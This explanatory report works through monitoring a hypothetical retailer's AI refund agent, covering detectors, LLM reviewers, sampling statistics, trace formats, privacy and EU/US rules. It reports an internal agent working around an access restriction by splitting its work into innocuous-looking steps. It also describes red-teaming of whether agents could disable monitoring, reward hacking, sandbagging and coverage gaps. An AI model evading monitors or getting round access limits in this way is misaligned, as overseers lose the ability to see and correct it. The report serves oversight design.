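A spending limit caps the loss even if nobody notices the fault. The retailer could stop all refunds for the rest of an hour once the total reaches four standard deviations above the average for that hour. For the hour after noon, when refunds average $82,000 with a standard deviation of $5,000, the limit would be $102,000.

Suppose that at noon the payment tool starts paying every refund twice. The total reaches the limit after about 37 minutes, by which time the retailer has overpaid $51,000. A second limit, capping refunds on each order at what the customer paid, would block the first duplicate of any full refund. Knight lacked a similar control. The SEC noted that the company did not compare the orders leaving its router with those that had entered it.

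The limit per order would also stop any of Fault A's refunds that took an order's total above its price. Neither limit would do much to stop Fault B. After the update, the noon total averages $87,000, which is still three standard deviations below the hourly limit, so it would exceed the limit in only about one in 740 noon hours. Limits are useful against sudden large losses, and control charts can find the smaller ones that persist.

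If hourly refund totals followed a bell curve, a normal hour would exceed the limit about once every three and a half years. Real totals have extreme hours more often than a bell curve predicts. If a product recall pushed legitimate refunds to $110,000 in one hour, about 200 customers would have to wait. Staff need a quick way to raise the limit in such an hour, but the agent must not be able to raise it.

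### Delayed settlement

The retailer can also approve a refund at once but hold the payment for a fixed time, H. If staff can cancel every wrong payment still on hold, the expected loss becomes

harm per hour × the average of (total delay − H), counting negative values as zero

If refunds were held for 24 hours, staff would usually discover Fault B before any of the excess money was paid out. They would still have to find the overpayments. After 12.4 hours, these would total $62,000, spread over about $1.1 million of pending refunds, none of which would look wrong. The retailer could run the same cases through the previous version of the agent and compare the amounts, but thousands of customers would have to wait a little longer for their refunds.

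A one-day hold on refunds hardly helps if sampled review is the only way to find Fault A, because most of the wrongful refunds would be weeks old by the time reviewers found it. The hold does nothing about Fault C unless the retailer also delays its messages. It works best with a detector, if staff can read the detector's flags within the day. Holding only the 1,000 daily repeat refunds would then protect against Fault A while delaying 2% of cases.

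Databases can use the same idea. The software marks a record as deleted, hides it, and erases it after 30 days. This uses some extra storage and may conflict with a customer's legal right to have data erased promptly. It also fails if the agent has permission to permanently erase the hidden records.

### Automatic pauses

With an automatic pause, the detector stops the agent without waiting for triage or a human decision. For a night-time alarm on Fault B, this saves nine hours, or $45,000.

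However, each false alarm then stops work when nothing is wrong. With a threshold of 5, the CUSUM raises a false alarm about every 19 days, and a one-hour pause delays about 2,000 cases. At $6 for each annoyed customer, that costs roughly $12,500 per false alarm, or more than $230,000 a year. Fault B would have to occur at night about five times a year to justify the pauses.

Two thresholds would work better. The chart could alert staff at 5 and pause the agent at 8. During Fault B it takes an average of 16 hours to reach 8, but a false alarm at that level occurs only about once in 13 months. During the day, staff would normally act before the pause. At night, the pause would come after about 16.5 hours in total, some three hours before staff would have stopped the agent themselves, and would save about $17,000.

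AI companies have accepted much longer stops as precautions after incidents, though not in response to automatic alarms. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company paused external security evaluations of unreleased models, and briefly paused internal ones, while it put new safeguards in place. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* reports that OpenAI paused one form of training for two weeks on models it intended to release, and put its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI described the cost and delay to its research as significant. It eventually wants severe alerts to trigger a fully automatic shutdown, but for now it relies on people and the 30-minute rule.

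A pause can be partial. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused access to an agent built for long tasks after seeing failures in limited internal use that its earlier tests had not covered. The company then restored limited access, with monitoring of whole trajectories and more control for users. The retailer could likewise let its agent keep answering questions and drafting refunds while staff approve the payments. With 500 reviews a day, staff could approve only 1% of the usual volume, so they would have to start with the most urgent cases.

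The retailer also has to decide what happens to cases already in progress. If the agent stops between paying a refund and recording it, the next person or program to open the case may pay it again. The payment tool should give each refund a unique number and block a second payment with the same number.

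## How are the two methods combined, and how well do the combinations work?

No single check reliably finds all three of the retailer's faults: the five wrongful refunds a day (Fault A), the rise in hourly refund totals (Fault B) and the wrong return window (Fault C). Google and OpenAI have both built systems that run several checks in layers, starting with the cheapest to run.

### A cheap scan, then closer reading

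In the usual design, a detector scans every case and flags a few. An LLM reviewer then reads the flagged cases in full and discards those with an innocent explanation, and people judge the rest. Software also sends a random sample of the unflagged cases for closer reading, because otherwise nobody would learn how much the detector misses.

The main reason for this order is cost. Suppose an LLM reviewer costs the retailer five cents per case. Reading all 50,000 daily cases would cost $2,500, more than the retailer spends on human review. If a detector flags 52 cases on an average day, two of them wrongful refunds, reading only those would cost less than $3.

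The table shows how the retailer could divide its 500 daily human reviews on a day when Fault A is the only fault. The LLM reviewer is assumed to catch 80% of faults and wrongly flag 5% of sound cases.

| Layer | Cases read per day | Cost per day | Cases sent to staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | 50,000 | Close to zero | None directly |
| LLM reviewer, flagged cases | 52 | $3 | 4 |
| LLM reviewer, random 5% of unflagged cases | 2,500 | $125 | 125 |
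| Staff, cases from the LLM reviewer | 129 | $516 | |
| Staff, purely random cases | 371 | $1,484 | |

Staff spend far more time on the random 5% than on the cases the detector flagged. The retailer could save most of that time by running the 5% sample for only two weeks each quarter. The purely random human reviews are still necessary because only they can find faults that both the detector and the LLM reviewer miss.

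The detector also limits what the later layers can find. The LLM reviewer could recognise Fault C, the wrong return window, but the detector flags unusual refunds, so only one or two of the 52 flagged cases would contain this fault, by coincidence. The reviewer would report them only if it were instructed to judge the whole case instead of just the reason for the flag. The random 5% sample would include about 75 Fault C cases a day.

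Layers can filter cases in series or flag them in parallel. Let r₁ and r₂ be the recall of two checks whose misses are unrelated. If a case has to pass both checks to reach a person, the combined recall is

r₁ × r₂

If either check can send the case onward, it is

1 − (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂)

Two independent checks that each catch 60% of faults would catch 36% in series, where both must flag a fault, and 84% in parallel, where either can. But running checks in parallel also adds up their false alarms, so it makes sense to run several fast detectors side by side and then have a slower, more precise check review what they flag.

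There is some evidence that layering monitors can reduce both cost and errors. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a monthly research summary, covers work from January 2026 on detecting jailbreaks, which are attempts by users to talk a model out of its safety rules. A language model that checks every request can double the cost of running the system if it is about as capable as the model it monitors. A probe adds almost no cost. Combining the two cut costs dramatically and lowered the error rate, but the result may not hold for mistakes an agent makes on its own.

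### Google's Agent Anomaly Detection

Google offers a layered system to businesses that build agents on its cloud platform. A lightweight first pass scans all traffic for statistical anomalies, and a language model then examines the unusual sessions in depth (Pogorelec, 2026, *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior*). Each finding comes with a severity level, a plain-language explanation and recommended actions. In September 2026 the system was available only as a private preview.

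Pogorelec gives the example of an agent that can list a company's inventory. A user asks to see 100 items at a time, and the agent keeps calling the listing tool, starting further down each time, until it has retrieved the entire catalogue. The agent may produce no errors and break no explicit policy, but the pattern is unusual.

This is a collective anomaly, since each call is ordinary by itself. Whether it is also a fault depends on who the user is. A warehouse manager may be checking stock, or a competitor may be copying the catalogue. Statistical detection can't distinguish these cases, so the example is a good case for a second layer. But the language model can't distinguish them either unless the trace records the user's identity and permissions.

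The system has detectors for four kinds of risk:

- tool misuse, such as manipulated inputs
- abuse of identity and privileges
- failures that spread or repeat, such as endless loops
- agents that abandon their role or bypass safeguards

It also looks for operational problems such as rising token use. Fault A might count as tool misuse. Fault C fits none of the four well, because the agent uses the right tools and stays in its proper role but writes the wrong number.

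Google is working on a feature that would help with Fault C. Achuth Narayan Rajagopal, a Google engineer quoted by Pogorelec, says users will be able to define anomalies for their own business in ordinary language, combine them with fixed rules and test them on past traffic. The retailer could then require the return window in every message to match the policy. Staff could test that rule on past traffic to see how many cases it flags, then check whether the flags are right. To measure its recall, they would also have to read some of the cases it didn't flag.

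Coverage depends on how the customer has set up its agents. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview*, agents without the required logging do not appear in the list of monitored agents. Eligible agents do appear, but Pogorelec notes that the system does not analyse their traces until the customer enables it. If the retailer had a test copy of its refund agent with tracing switched off, the dashboard would not show it. The payment provider's list of programs with permission to issue refunds would be a better starting point for finding every agent.

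### OpenAI's four layers

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the system the company uses to monitor agents internally. Activation probes come first, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. People respond to the results. The system also sends a random 5% of unflagged activity on to the closer checks.

A retailer that rents its model from a vendor usually can't use probes, so it would need a statistical detector as its first layer. The rest of the design is easy to copy on a smaller scale. For instance, an investigative agent could look up the payment provider's record or the customer's earlier orders, whereas an LLM reviewer can judge only the trace it receives.

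But close automated reading can be expensive. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes how METR used AI to analyse about 1,300 transcripts from the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Some transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and METR spent roughly $400,000, or about $300 per transcript. The eight-line traces of a refund agent would cost a tiny fraction of that to read, but at $300 per transcript even an AI company would not apply its most thorough check to everything.

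### Estimating how many faults the detector missed

The random sample of unflagged cases lets the retailer estimate its detector's recall in live use. Suppose the refund agent handles 700,000 cases in two weeks and the detector flags 730. Staff read all 730 and confirm that 30 have Fault A. A random 5% of the other cases, about 35,000, contains two more.

Each case in the sample stands for 20 unflagged cases, so the estimated number of missed faults is

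2 / 0.05 = 40

The estimated recall is therefore

30 / (30 + 40) = 43%

This estimate rests on only two cases. Chance could easily have produced one, which would put the estimated recall at 60%, or three, which would put it at 33%.

The Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events, gives a 95% range of 0.24 to 7.2 for the average number of faults in such a sample. With an average of 0.24, the chance of finding two or more would be 2.5%, and with an average of 7.2, the chance of finding two or fewer would also be 2.5%. Dividing both limits by 0.05 gives between 5 and 144 missed faults, which puts recall between 17% and 86%.

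The range is very wide but still informative. Suppose the detector had caught 90% of the faults in a set of test cases. If it did equally well in live use, the 30 faults it caught would imply about three missed ones, and a 5% sample would have only about a 1% chance of containing two or more of them. The retailer should therefore conclude that live recall is below 90%, probably because the test cases were easier than real ones. The conclusion would be weaker if both missed refunds went to the same customer, because they might then have a single cause and count as little more than one observation.

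Even a sample with no faults would be compatible with up to 60 missed faults by the rule of three, and so with a recall as low as 33%.

Sampling for longer narrows the range, but sampling from the cases likely to contain the fault helps more. The table's last row assumes that all of Fault A's refunds are among the roughly 14,000 cases in two weeks that involve an order with an earlier refund.

| Sample of unflagged cases | Cases read | Faults found | Estimated recall | 95% range |
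|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of all, for two weeks | 35,000 | 2 | 43% | 17% to 86% |
| 5% of all, for ten weeks | 175,000 | 10 | 43% | 29% to 61% |
| Half of the repeat refunds, for two weeks | 7,000 | 20 | 43% | 35% to 51% |

The targeted sample needs only a fifth as much reading as the two-week sample of all cases and gives a much more precise answer. Reading the 7,000 cases would take all of the staff's review time for two weeks. The targeted sample provides no information about wrongful refunds on other orders, so the retailer should keep reviewing at least a small sample of those. The ten-week estimate assumes that neither the agent nor the detector changes in that time.

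### Can an AI reviewer read the sample?

Human review of 35,000 cases at $4 each would cost $140,000. An LLM reviewer at five cents per case would cost $1,750, so the retailer would probably use one. The LLM reviewer's errors would then affect the estimate.

Hall and Thompson measured such errors on agent transcripts that METR's human reviewers had labelled. At a 5% false-positive rate, the best models caught nearly all cases of reward hacking, in which an agent cheats on its task, and about 80% of cases of sandbagging, in which an agent hides what it can do. The sandbagging cases were partly artificial, because their creators had typically told a model to sabotage a task and then edited those instructions out of its reasoning.

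Hall and Thompson conclude that AI reviewers are extremely useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is, but don't seem feasible where it is very important to catch nearly every case. With the retailer's numbers, the first point holds only for common faults. Suppose an LLM reviewer with 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate reads the 35,000 sampled cases. Corrected for the reviewer's errors, the estimate for Fault C would be 3%, give or take 0.4 percentage points, and the estimate for Fault A would be 0.01%, give or take 0.3 points. The Fault A estimate is useless because the random variation in the number of false flags is far larger than the total number of wrongful refunds in the sample.

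For rare faults, people therefore have to confirm the LLM reviewer's flags. In this sample there would be about 1,750 flags, which would cost $7,000 to check. The retailer must also allow for faults that the LLM reviewer missed. If it catches 80%, the two confirmed cases imply

2 / (0.05 × 0.8) = 50

missed faults instead of 40, and the detector's recall falls to about 38%.

Reviewers' misses matter less here. If reviewers overlook 30% of faults in both the flagged and the sampled cases, the two counts shrink in proportion and the estimated recall stays the same. But the estimate would be too high if the unflagged faults were also harder for people to recognise, which seems likely.

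METR warned that the model it used, GPT-5.6 Sol, would often uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The agent's explanation might then persuade both the LLM reviewer and the person who checks its verdict. Hall and Thompson also tried two newer Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, but both refused to label the transcripts. A monitoring system should record refusals as unreviewed cases. If it counts unflagged transcripts as clean, the agent will appear to have no problems when the reviewing model has refused every transcript.

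### What OpenAI's monitoring has found

The most detailed results come from an AI developer, OpenAI, monitoring its own agents, and they mostly concern coding. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports the company's figures from March 2026, when a single model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, reviewed each session within 30 minutes of its end.

| Measure | OpenAI's figure, March 2026 |
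|---|---|
| Period | Five months |
| Coding sessions monitored | Tens of millions |
| Real conversations at the highest severity | None |
| Conversations at moderate severity | About 1,000 |
| Traffic outside monitoring | Less than 0.1% |

The moderate alerts amount to at most about one session in 20,000, which is even rarer than Fault A. Many came from employees who were deliberately testing the system. Others were real and led to repairs. One agent got an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around it. It split its work into small steps so that no single step looked suspicious, then switched to an approach that respected the restriction. OpenAI found that its prompt had encouraged the workarounds and changed the wording. Similar incidents became less frequent but did not stop.

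The lack of alerts at the highest level could mean that no agent schemed or that the monitor missed some that did. OpenAI said it could not yet confidently measure how much the monitor missed in real traffic. The monitor had performed perfectly in a test in which an agent tries to sabotage code, but OpenAI considered that test easier than real use in several respects.

*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a later three-week exercise by one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. Using OpenAI's code and the monitor's instructions, they examined how much agent activity the company monitored and whether agents could disable or subvert the monitoring. They estimated that it covered roughly 75% to 94% of internal agentic traffic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's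 Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026).

That is much lower than the 99.9% implied by the March figures, but the two don't necessarily conflict. The March figure covered coding agents, while the later one covered internal agents in general. The later figure was also for the system as it stood on 21 July, while OpenAI was expanding it. The retailer could produce the same discrepancy by reporting 100% coverage of its refund agent and leaving out the agents that its marketing and purchasing departments use.

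The researchers also found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. OpenAI told METR that it had since fixed all those that affected its live safeguards, but METR has not checked the fixes. Because of such weaknesses, a missed fault may not be due to chance. An agent that can switch off its monitor can hide everything it does afterwards, and estimates of average recall don't account for this.

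In October, OpenAI reported that in tests on recorded incidents, the layered system flagged 79.6% as urgent and 91.4% at its widest setting. The share flagged as urgent ranged from 20.4% to 79.6%, depending on which model did the reviewing.

These results are more useful than the March figures because they include misses. They also suggest the choice of reviewing model matters more than the threshold. Widening the setting raised recall by about 12 percentage points, while the lowest- and highest-scoring models differed by 59. If the retailer's vendor replaced the model behind its LLM reviewer, recall could change severalfold even if the refund agent stayed the same. The retailer could check for this by keeping 100 confirmed cases of Fault C and running them through the reviewer after every update. If recall were 80%, this test would measure it to within about eight points.

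Incomplete coverage would reduce the 79.6%. If incidents were equally common in monitored and unmonitored activity, and coverage still matched the outside researchers' estimate for July, the system would urgently flag between 60% and 75% of all incidents. The true figure may be higher because OpenAI has expanded its monitoring, or lower if agents misbehave more in the unusual setups that monitoring tends to miss.

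Some comparisons use the number of flags as a measure of behaviour. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that its GPT-6 Astra model received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as another model, Sol. That means Astra misbehaved half as much only if the monitor catches the same share of each model's misbehaviour. If it caught 80% of Sol's and 40% of Astra's, the two would have behaved equally badly. Reviewing a random sample of each model's unflagged tasks could show whether Astra misbehaved less or the monitor missed more of its misbehaviour.

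### GovAI's objection

GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* argues that outsiders cannot tell from published figures how well the whole process works. GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, examined "offline" monitoring, which checks an agent's actions afterwards. It wrote the paper before OpenAI published its October results, and knew of only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, that had published anything about such monitoring.

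It criticizes Anthropic over what happens after a monitor flags a transcript. Anthropic tests its monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to contain the kind of harm a misaligned agent might do, and reports how often the monitors flag them. But later filters can discard a flagged transcript before anyone reads it. According to figures collected by Pistillo and colleagues, people at Anthropic read about 50 of the roughly 100,000 transcripts that its monitors flag each week. If staff chose those 50 at random, a flagged attack would have a one in 2,000 chance of reaching a person. The filters must do far better than that for the monitoring to be effective, and the flag rate alone doesn't show whether they do.

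In March, OpenAI reported that its monitor had flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported. GovAI points out that this test reveals little if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. Suppose 40 of 100 incidents are obvious and 60 are subtle, and a monitor catches 95% of the obvious ones and 20% of the subtle ones. Its recall is 50%, but if employees report only obvious incidents, a test on their reports will give 95%.

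The same problem affects the October tests to some extent. Recorded incidents are more convincing than invented attacks because they really happened, but they are recorded only after someone or something notices them. OpenAI also tests its system on simulated attacks and audits current internal traffic. An audit of random unflagged traffic avoids this bias because it doesn't depend on anyone or anything having noticed an incident before.

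The retailer can follow Fault A through its process to see the effect of the later stages. Of 70 wrongful refunds in two weeks, the detector flags 30. The next two rows show the results if the LLM reviewer passes 80% of those on to staff and staff recognise 70% of what reaches them.

| Stage | Wrongful refunds left | Share of all 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent makes the refund | 70 | 100% |
| Detector flags it | 30 | 43% |
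| LLM reviewer passes it on | 24 | 34% |
| Staff recognise it | 17 | 24% |

A vendor could truthfully advertise this detector as catching 90% of test cases, while the retailer acts on 24% of real ones.

Even so, the combination is far better than random human review alone. At 24% recall, staff recognise an average of 1.2 wrongful refunds a day and have about a 70% chance of finding at least one on the first day. With 500 random reviews alone, the chance of finding one on a given day is 3.4%. Low recall is therefore tolerable for a fault that repeats, but much more dangerous for an action that does all its damage at once, such as deleting a database.

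GovAI asks companies to make five changes, four of them to what they report:

1. The share of model outputs that they monitor, for each type of use.
2. The share of synthetic attacks that the process sends to human review.
3. The share of those that human reviewers then escalate.
4. The time between an attack and its detection.
5. Synthetic attacks that resemble the attacks a real misaligned AI might make, since the second and third figures mean little otherwise.

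The figures published since then provide part of what GovAI asks for. The outside exercise at OpenAI produced an estimate of coverage, though for internal traffic as a whole. The October percentages measure how often the system flags an incident, which is closer to the second item than the March figures were, but they don't show what staff did with the flags. The 30-minute figure from March measures the delay from the end of a session, while GovAI asks for the delay from the harmful act.

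Publishing everything could be risky, because an agent that learned which activity goes unmonitored might misbehave there, and human attackers could use the same information. But overall shares and delays reveal much less than a list of unmonitored systems would. A company could also give the details to an outside evaluator and publish only the totals.

### Results from other businesses

All the live results above come from AI developers monitoring agents within their own companies, and none from a bank, a retailer or a hospital. In a testimonial published by Google Cloud, the German bank Commerzbank says it is "actively evaluating" two Google services for registering agents and enforcing policies on them. It describes these services as important for observing and auditing its agents but gives no figures on faults found or missed.

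A small demonstration by Google is closer to an ordinary business task. InfoQ's *Google Open Sources Ambient Quality Agent (AQuA)* (2026) describes a free tool that reads an agent's live sessions, verifies recurring failures and looks for their causes in the agent's code. Developers used its findings to change an agent's prompt and then replayed 32 sessions. The agent skipped seat selection in two sessions, down from 15, and left out dietary preferences in none, down from seven.

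Improvements this large are unlikely to be due to chance, so the prompt changes probably worked. But the replay is weak evidence about detection because the faults were so common. Someone reading five of the 32 sessions at random would have had a 97% chance of seeing the seat-selection fault. The replay doesn't show whether the tool would find a fault that occurs once in 10,000 cases.

OpenAI's percentages may not apply to a business like the retailer's. OpenAI's agents write code in long sessions and can misbehave in many ways, whereas a refund agent performs a few actions under written rules, which should make it easier to monitor. The retailer can also use its independent records of orders and payments to confirm many faults without interpreting an agent's reasoning. But it can't inspect the model's activations or retrain the model, and it has far fewer specialists to investigate alerts.

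The retailer would therefore learn more from its own sample of unflagged cases than from another company's results. The two-week exercise would cost about $12,000, including the LLM reviewer and human checks of all the flags. That is as much as Fault A costs the retailer in 60 days, so it would be hard to justify for this fault alone, but easier if the same sample also measured how well the detector finds larger losses.

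## Who can see an agent's actions, and who is obliged to watch them?

When an agent issues a refund, at least three companies are involved. None of them sees the whole process, so each could notice a fault that the others would miss. The model's developer receives the agent's prompts and returns the responses. The retailer holds the orders, the returns policy and the warehouse records, and the payment firm moves the money.

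| Company | What it sees | A fault that only it could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Model calls from many businesses | Someone tries the same trick, almost word for word, on the agents of 200 shops, once at each |
| Retailer | Its own orders, messages, refunds and warehouse records | The agent refunds a kettle that the customer claims to have posted, but no parcel arrives |
| Payment firm | Payments and refunds at many shops | One card collects refunds from 60 shops in a week |

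The developer could spot the repeated trick but couldn't tell which refunds were wrong, because it has no order records. The payment firm could spot the heavily used card even if the 60 shops used different models, but it wouldn't know what anyone had said.

Different parties can also see different faults from the earlier sections. Both the retailer and the payment firm can count refunds per purchase, which reveals Fault A (the five wrongful refunds a day), and chart the hourly totals, which reveals Fault B. Fault C, the wrong return window, never reaches the payment firm. The policy and the message both pass through the developer's model, so the developer could find Fault C, but only if it thought to compare them.

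The developer also sees individual calls but can't tell which ones belong to the same case. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed business customers' tool calls one at a time and could not reconstruct the longer sequences they belonged to. If the developer picked model calls at random, a case with 40 calls would be ten times as likely to appear as the kettle case, which needs four. The developer can't weight the results to correct for this without knowing which calls belong together.

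### Shared trace formats

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does. Each operation is recorded as a "span", with a name, a start time, an end time and labelled details. Each span also includes the ID of its trace, the set of related operations it belongs to, and usually the ID of the operation that started it, so software can reconstruct the sequence.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* define spans for creating an agent, invoking it, running a workflow and executing a tool. The kettle case would have one span for the agent's run, containing spans for the model calls and the three tool calls. A monitoring product that follows the conventions could read this trace no matter which company built the agent.

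The conventions still have "Development" status and keep changing. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, lists changes in each of five successive versions. One renamed the field for the model's provider, and another made the tool's name a required part of each tool span's name. Suppose the retailer's detector counts refunds by matching a particular span name. If an upgrade changes that name, the count drops to zero. A chart set to flag falls as well as rises will trigger an alarm within the hour, but if it flags only rises, the retailer will get no alarm and may think nothing is wrong.

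Even within one company, the links between records can be missing. The monitoring vendor Honeycomb requires a conversation identifier to group an agent's spans into sessions. *TrajectoryDB* (Zheng and Yang, 2027) reports that without such identifiers, software has to infer which requests belong together. In a month of records from a production system, Zheng and Yang found that requests in the same workflow could be hours or days apart, and that a few sessions lasted weeks.

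A customer might ask for a refund on Monday and send a photo of the cracked kettle on Thursday. If the retailer's software ends a trace after an hour without activity, it will record this case as two traces. The policy lookup will be in the first and the refund in the second, so a detector that checks for the usual order of actions will raise a false alarm.

The conventions also don't cover who authorised an agent to act or under what limits, as TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI Spec Has an Implicit Reader* points out, although they do identify which version of the agent ran. The retailer could add the agent's spending limit as a custom field, but other companies' tools wouldn't be able to interpret it.

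Records are hardest to link when different companies hold them. A request can carry a trace identifier, but the company that receives it doesn't have to store it. Matching records by time and amount is unreliable because several refunds can be for the same amount at about the same time. The agent pays about 35 refunds a minute, so if 2% of them are for exactly $38, the refund for the kettle will have, on average, 1.4 others of the same amount within a minute either side. The retailer can solve this by attaching its case number to every payment request and saving the identifier that the developer returns with each response. That links the retailer's records to those of each supplier, but it doesn't let the developer or the payment firm see other companies' records.

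### Deleted records and masked conversations

The same records contain customers' private conversations, which limits who may keep or read them.

Some businesses have a zero-data-retention agreement with the model's developer, so the developer doesn't store their prompts and responses after answering. It can still run a detector on each request as it arrives, but it has no records of past work for people to sample. When it learns about a new kind of fault, it also can't search old traffic for it, the way Anthropic searched its stored transcripts for intrusions.

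The retailer can keep its own traces, and how long it keeps them matters for rare faults. Staff have a 3.4% chance of finding Fault A each day, so there is a 35% chance that they will take more than 30 days to find it. In those cases, a retailer that deletes traces after 30 days will already have lost the evidence of the first wrongful refunds. Keeping traces for six months cuts the chance of losing that evidence before staff find the fault to about 0.2%.

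The EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets organisations use personal data only for specified purposes and only as far as necessary. Quality checks are still possible, but the rule is a good reason to mask names, addresses and card numbers before staff read a trace. Masking can also hide faults. If the software blanks out order numbers, three refunds on one order look the same as single refunds on three orders, so neither a reviewer nor a detector can find Fault A. Replacing each order number with the same code every time it appears avoids this problem. Masking doesn't hide Fault C, because a return window isn't personal data.

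Letting customers refuse review creates a bias that a larger sample can't correct. Suppose 20% refuse, and the agent misstates the return window in 6% of their cases and 3% of the others. The true rate is 3.6%, but reviewers will measure 3% however many cases they read.

### Reports on groups instead of individuals

In December 2024, Anthropic researchers described Clio, a system for studying conversations without having people read them. It works in steps:

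1. A language model extracts chosen attributes from each conversation, such as its topic, and leaves out personal details.
2. Software converts these short descriptions into lists of numbers and groups similar ones.
3. A language model writes a title and summary for each group.
4. The system drops groups that are too small and checks the summaries for anything that could identify a person.

Clio recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy in a test on invented conversations. Recognising topics is easier than recognising faults, and that figure doesn't measure how well Clio would detect a refund agent's mistakes. Clio also found a network of accounts generating spam to manipulate search engines. None of their conversations broke Anthropic's rules on its own, so a person reading a random sample would probably have passed them all. Anthropic excluded some organisations with zero-retention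 agreements from the analysis.

If the retailer's vendor ran such a system and extracted the return window stated in each message, Fault C would appear as a group of about 1,500 messages a day stating a 60-day window, and nobody would have to open a case. Fault A would probably not appear at all, because the minimum group size that protects individuals by hiding rare patterns also hides rare faults. With a minimum of 50 customers, Fault A's five daily refunds would take at least ten days to qualify, even if the software put them all in one group.

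Others have since built on this approach. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), a study by OpenAI and academic economists, classified a large sample of messages by software so that no researcher read them. Google researchers designed a system called Urania (2025) that adds differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one conversation can affect the published result. For every possible result,

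P(result with the conversation) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it)

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. Software usually follows this rule by adding random noise to a count before publishing it. If each customer has one conversation and ε is 0.5, 95% of published counts are within six of the true number. An error of six hardly matters in a count of 1,500 wrong messages, but a count of five wrongful refunds could be published as anything from −1 to 11.

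Grouped reports therefore work like a detector for common patterns, but they can't replace sampled review because they don't let a reader open individual cases to check whether a pattern is a fault. The vendor could report the group of 60-day promises to the retailer, whose staff can check the cases against the policy.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed monitoring duties of the rules described here, but like the US rules below, it doesn't set a sampling rate, a maximum detection delay or a limit on false alarms.

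The EU AI Act's monitoring duties apply only to high-risk systems. The European Commission says the Act's rules for AI systems also cover agents, but an ordinary refund agent is probably not high-risk. A Commission presentation, circulated as the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), gives customer-service chatbots as an example of a system that is not high-risk. The retailer would still have to tell customers they are dealing with an AI. If the agent also decided which customers were creditworthy enough to pay by instalments, that would be a high-risk use listed in Annex III of the Act.

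The Act separates the provider, which develops a system or puts it into service under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it.

| Article | Who | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can log events automatically throughout its life | 2 December 2027 for uses in Annex III, 2 August 2028 for regulated products in Annex I |
| 26 | Deployer | Monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months | The same dates |
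| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse performance data under a written plan | 2 August 2026, but without practical effect until the dates above |
| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents by a deadline | As for Article 72 |

The later dates come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the chapter that classifies systems as high-risk, but FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows that the Act's general start date stayed at 2 August 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems becomes applicable* records Articles 72 and 73 as applicable since then. The later dates and this record can both be correct. The Commission explained in its presentation that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply, so high-risk duties elsewhere in the Act apply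 to no one before then. Its example was Article 86, but the same reasoning fits Articles 72 and 73.

Systems already in use on the later dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

The logging duty in *Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, is broad. Logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and must support monitoring by both the provider and the deployer. The article sets minimum log contents, such as the start and end time of each use, only for remote biometric identification. For an instalment agent, it doesn't specify a trace format or expressly require a record of the agent's spending limit.

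Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must monitor a system "on the basis of the instructions for use". The provider's instructions could therefore set a review rate, even though the law doesn't. Deployers must also assign competent people to oversee the system, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk as the Act defines it. The six-month rule covers only logs the deployer controls, so it doesn't require the retailer to obtain records its model vendor holds.

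The European Commission's *Article 72* requires providers to collect data "actively and systematically" throughout a system's life, in proportion to its risks, so waiting for complaints would probably not be enough. The Commission must publish guidance with a template for the monitoring plan by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk rules apply. Article 72 doesn't require any specific measures, though the template could recommend some.

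A retailer that builds its own instalment agent on a rented model is both provider and deployer, so it has all four duties. But it does not see the model's behaviour at other shops or the customer's refunds elsewhere. Article 25 partly addresses this by requiring the provider and its suppliers of components and services to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. The 2026 amendments made breaches of that requirement finable.

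The deadline for reporting an incident starts only when someone notices it. The European Commission's *Article 73* gives a provider at most 15 days after it or the deployer becomes aware of a serious incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. If an agent caused serious harm on 1 March and nobody noticed until 12 May, 72 days later, a report on 27 May would still meet the 15-day limit. A company that monitors badly could therefore meet every reporting deadline, although it might breach Article 72. GovAI's proposed disclosures would include the time from an attack to its detection, which these deadlines do not cover.

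### US rules for banks and medical devices

In April 2026 the main US bank regulators replaced their guidance on model risk, the risk of financial harm from decisions based on a model's output. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* excludes generative and agentic AI in a footnote, on the grounds that both are new and changing fast.

If a bank ran the refund agent, the guidance, including its advice on validation, would probably cover an isolation forest that looked for unusual refunds, because an isolation forest is a statistical model. It would not cover the agent itself, nor an LLM reviewer that read the agent's traces, nor a simple spending limit.

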